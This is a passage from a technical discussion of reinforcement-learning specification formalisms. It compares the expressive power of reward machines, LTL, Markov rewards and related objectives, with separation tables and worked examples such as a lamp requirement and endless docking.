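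Donnelly and colleagues compare their machines with ordinary reward machines, but the two differ in their labels as well as their memory. Their monitor matches events to patterns such as move(x, y), which carry a direction and a distance, whereas an ordinary reward machine reads labels from a finite vocabulary. In one example, an agent that moves north by some distance must next move south by the same distance. If the agent has finitely many actions, only finitely many distances are possible, and an ordinary machine can use one state for each.

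### Are reward machines less expressive than LTL?

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a doctoral thesis, equates reward machines with regular expressions and ranks them below LTL on the grounds mentioned earlier, that they cannot express specifications over an infinite sequence. This reason is too broad, since a discounted reward machine can express "never leave the room" by a threshold. Whether the conclusion is right depends on what we compare:

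| Comparison | Does LTL express everything reward machines do? | Do reward machines express everything LTL does? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite runs, fixed labels | No | Yes |
| Infinite traces, threshold on discounted return, fixed labels | No | No |
| The same, with finite-memory labels | No | No |
| The same, with non-anticipating labels | Yes | No |
| Rankings of policies, fixed labels | No | No |

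On finite runs, the reverse of the claim is true. If the last step has its own label, a reward machine can give a reward at the end for any regular pattern, while LTL can express only the aperiodic ones. The claim also fails on infinite traces. For example, take the requirement that a lamp be on at every even-numbered step. A two-state machine that gives −1 whenever the lamp is off at an even step expresses this requirement with a threshold of "at least 0", but Wolper proved that no LTL formula expresses it.

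With finite-memory labels, LTL can express the lamp requirement and every other omega-regular one, but reward machines with an irrational threshold can express requirements that are not omega-regular. Suppose the reward is 1 at each docking step, the discount is 1/2, and the return must be at least c, where c is an irrational number between 0 and 2. Some sequence of dockings has a return of exactly c. After each step of that sequence, the agent needs a particular return from the remaining steps to reach c. If it needed the same return at two different times, the binary digits of c would repeat and c would be rational. The needed returns are therefore all different, and for any two of them, some continuation is good enough for one but not for the other. An automaton would need infinitely many states to distinguish them, so no finite automaton can check this requirement.

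The thesis's claim is correct in the fourth row. Over non-anticipating labels, discounted reward machines express exactly the open and closed requirements. LTL expresses all of these and others, including ENDLESS DOCKING.

The discounted sum, rather than the machine itself, limits reward machines there. If we instead accept a trace when the machine gives a reward of 1 infinitely often, two states are enough for ENDLESS DOCKING.

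### Separations and restrictions

The next table shows whether each separation remains when both formalisms may use any labels of the given kind. "Gap" means that the formalism named first can still express something the other cannot. Every row concerns rankings of stationary policies, except the one on counting machines, which needs policies that can count steps.

| Separation | One transition | Finite memory | Anything in the past | Anything in the trace | Also the policy |
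|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL over discounted reward machines | gap | gap | gap | none | none |
| Markov rewards over LTL | gap | gap | gap | gap | gap |
| LTL over limit averages | gap | none | gap | none | none |
| Discounted Markov rewards over limit averages | gap | gap | none | none | none |
| Reward machines over Markov rewards | gap | none | none | none | none |
| Counting machines over reward machines | gap | gap | none | none | none |
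| Functions of policies over functions of traces | gap | gap | gap | gap | none |

The last row covers both policies that differ only in states they never reach and the objective of choosing an action with probability at least 0.5.

### The conditions that Subramani and colleagues propose

Subramani and colleagues doubt that better definitions would remove the technicalities that some of their proofs exploit, because almost any formal definition of an informal idea can be "gamed". Besides the limited precision and continuous wrappers mentioned earlier, they suggest repeating the comparison with monotonic or computable wrappers, or with a cap on the number of reward functions.

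The cap on the number of reward functions addresses a collapse like the one involving the label "ok". In one multi-objective formalism, the designer chooses several Markov reward functions and combines their expected returns with an arbitrary function. If each transition has its own reward function, the expected returns give the expected discounted number of times the policy makes each transition. For stationary policies, these numbers determine the probability of every trace, so the combining function can encode any objective that depends only on those probabilities. An environment with 100 states and four actions would need 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 reward functions, which a modest cap would rule out.

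Allowing policies with memory also prevents this encoding. Suppose there is one state and two actions. One policy flips a coin at every step, and another flips a coin once and repeats the chosen action forever. Both take each action equally often on average, so their lists are identical. A reward machine that outputs a reward of 1 for repeating the previous action gives the second policy twice the expected return of the first.

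Monotonicity matters most when the wrapper applies to the expected return. A strictly increasing wrapper never changes the ranking of policies, so it adds no expressive power to Markov rewards. Subramani and colleagues use a non-monotonic wrapper, the absolute value, to rank AB and BA above AA and BB. They choose rewards that give AB and BA opposite expected returns and give the other two 0.

Continuity has a more selective effect on wrappers that apply to each trace's return, but it does rule out ENDLESS DOCKING. Two traces that agree for long enough have almost the same return, so a continuous wrapper must give them almost the same score, even if only one of them docks infinitely often. Requiring the wrapper to be computable has the same effect, because a program that reads a real number digit by digit can compute only continuous functions.

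But requiring the wrapper to be continuous still does not separate Markov rewards from reward machines. With suitable rewards and a small discount, every trace has a different return. In the docking example with discount 1/3, traces with close returns must agree for a long time, so any score that depends continuously on the trace is a continuous function of this return. The returns of reward machines and counting machines all depend continuously on the trace, so a single Markov reward with a continuous wrapper can reproduce any of them. To separate these formalisms, a comparison would have to limit the precision of the return or require a larger discount.
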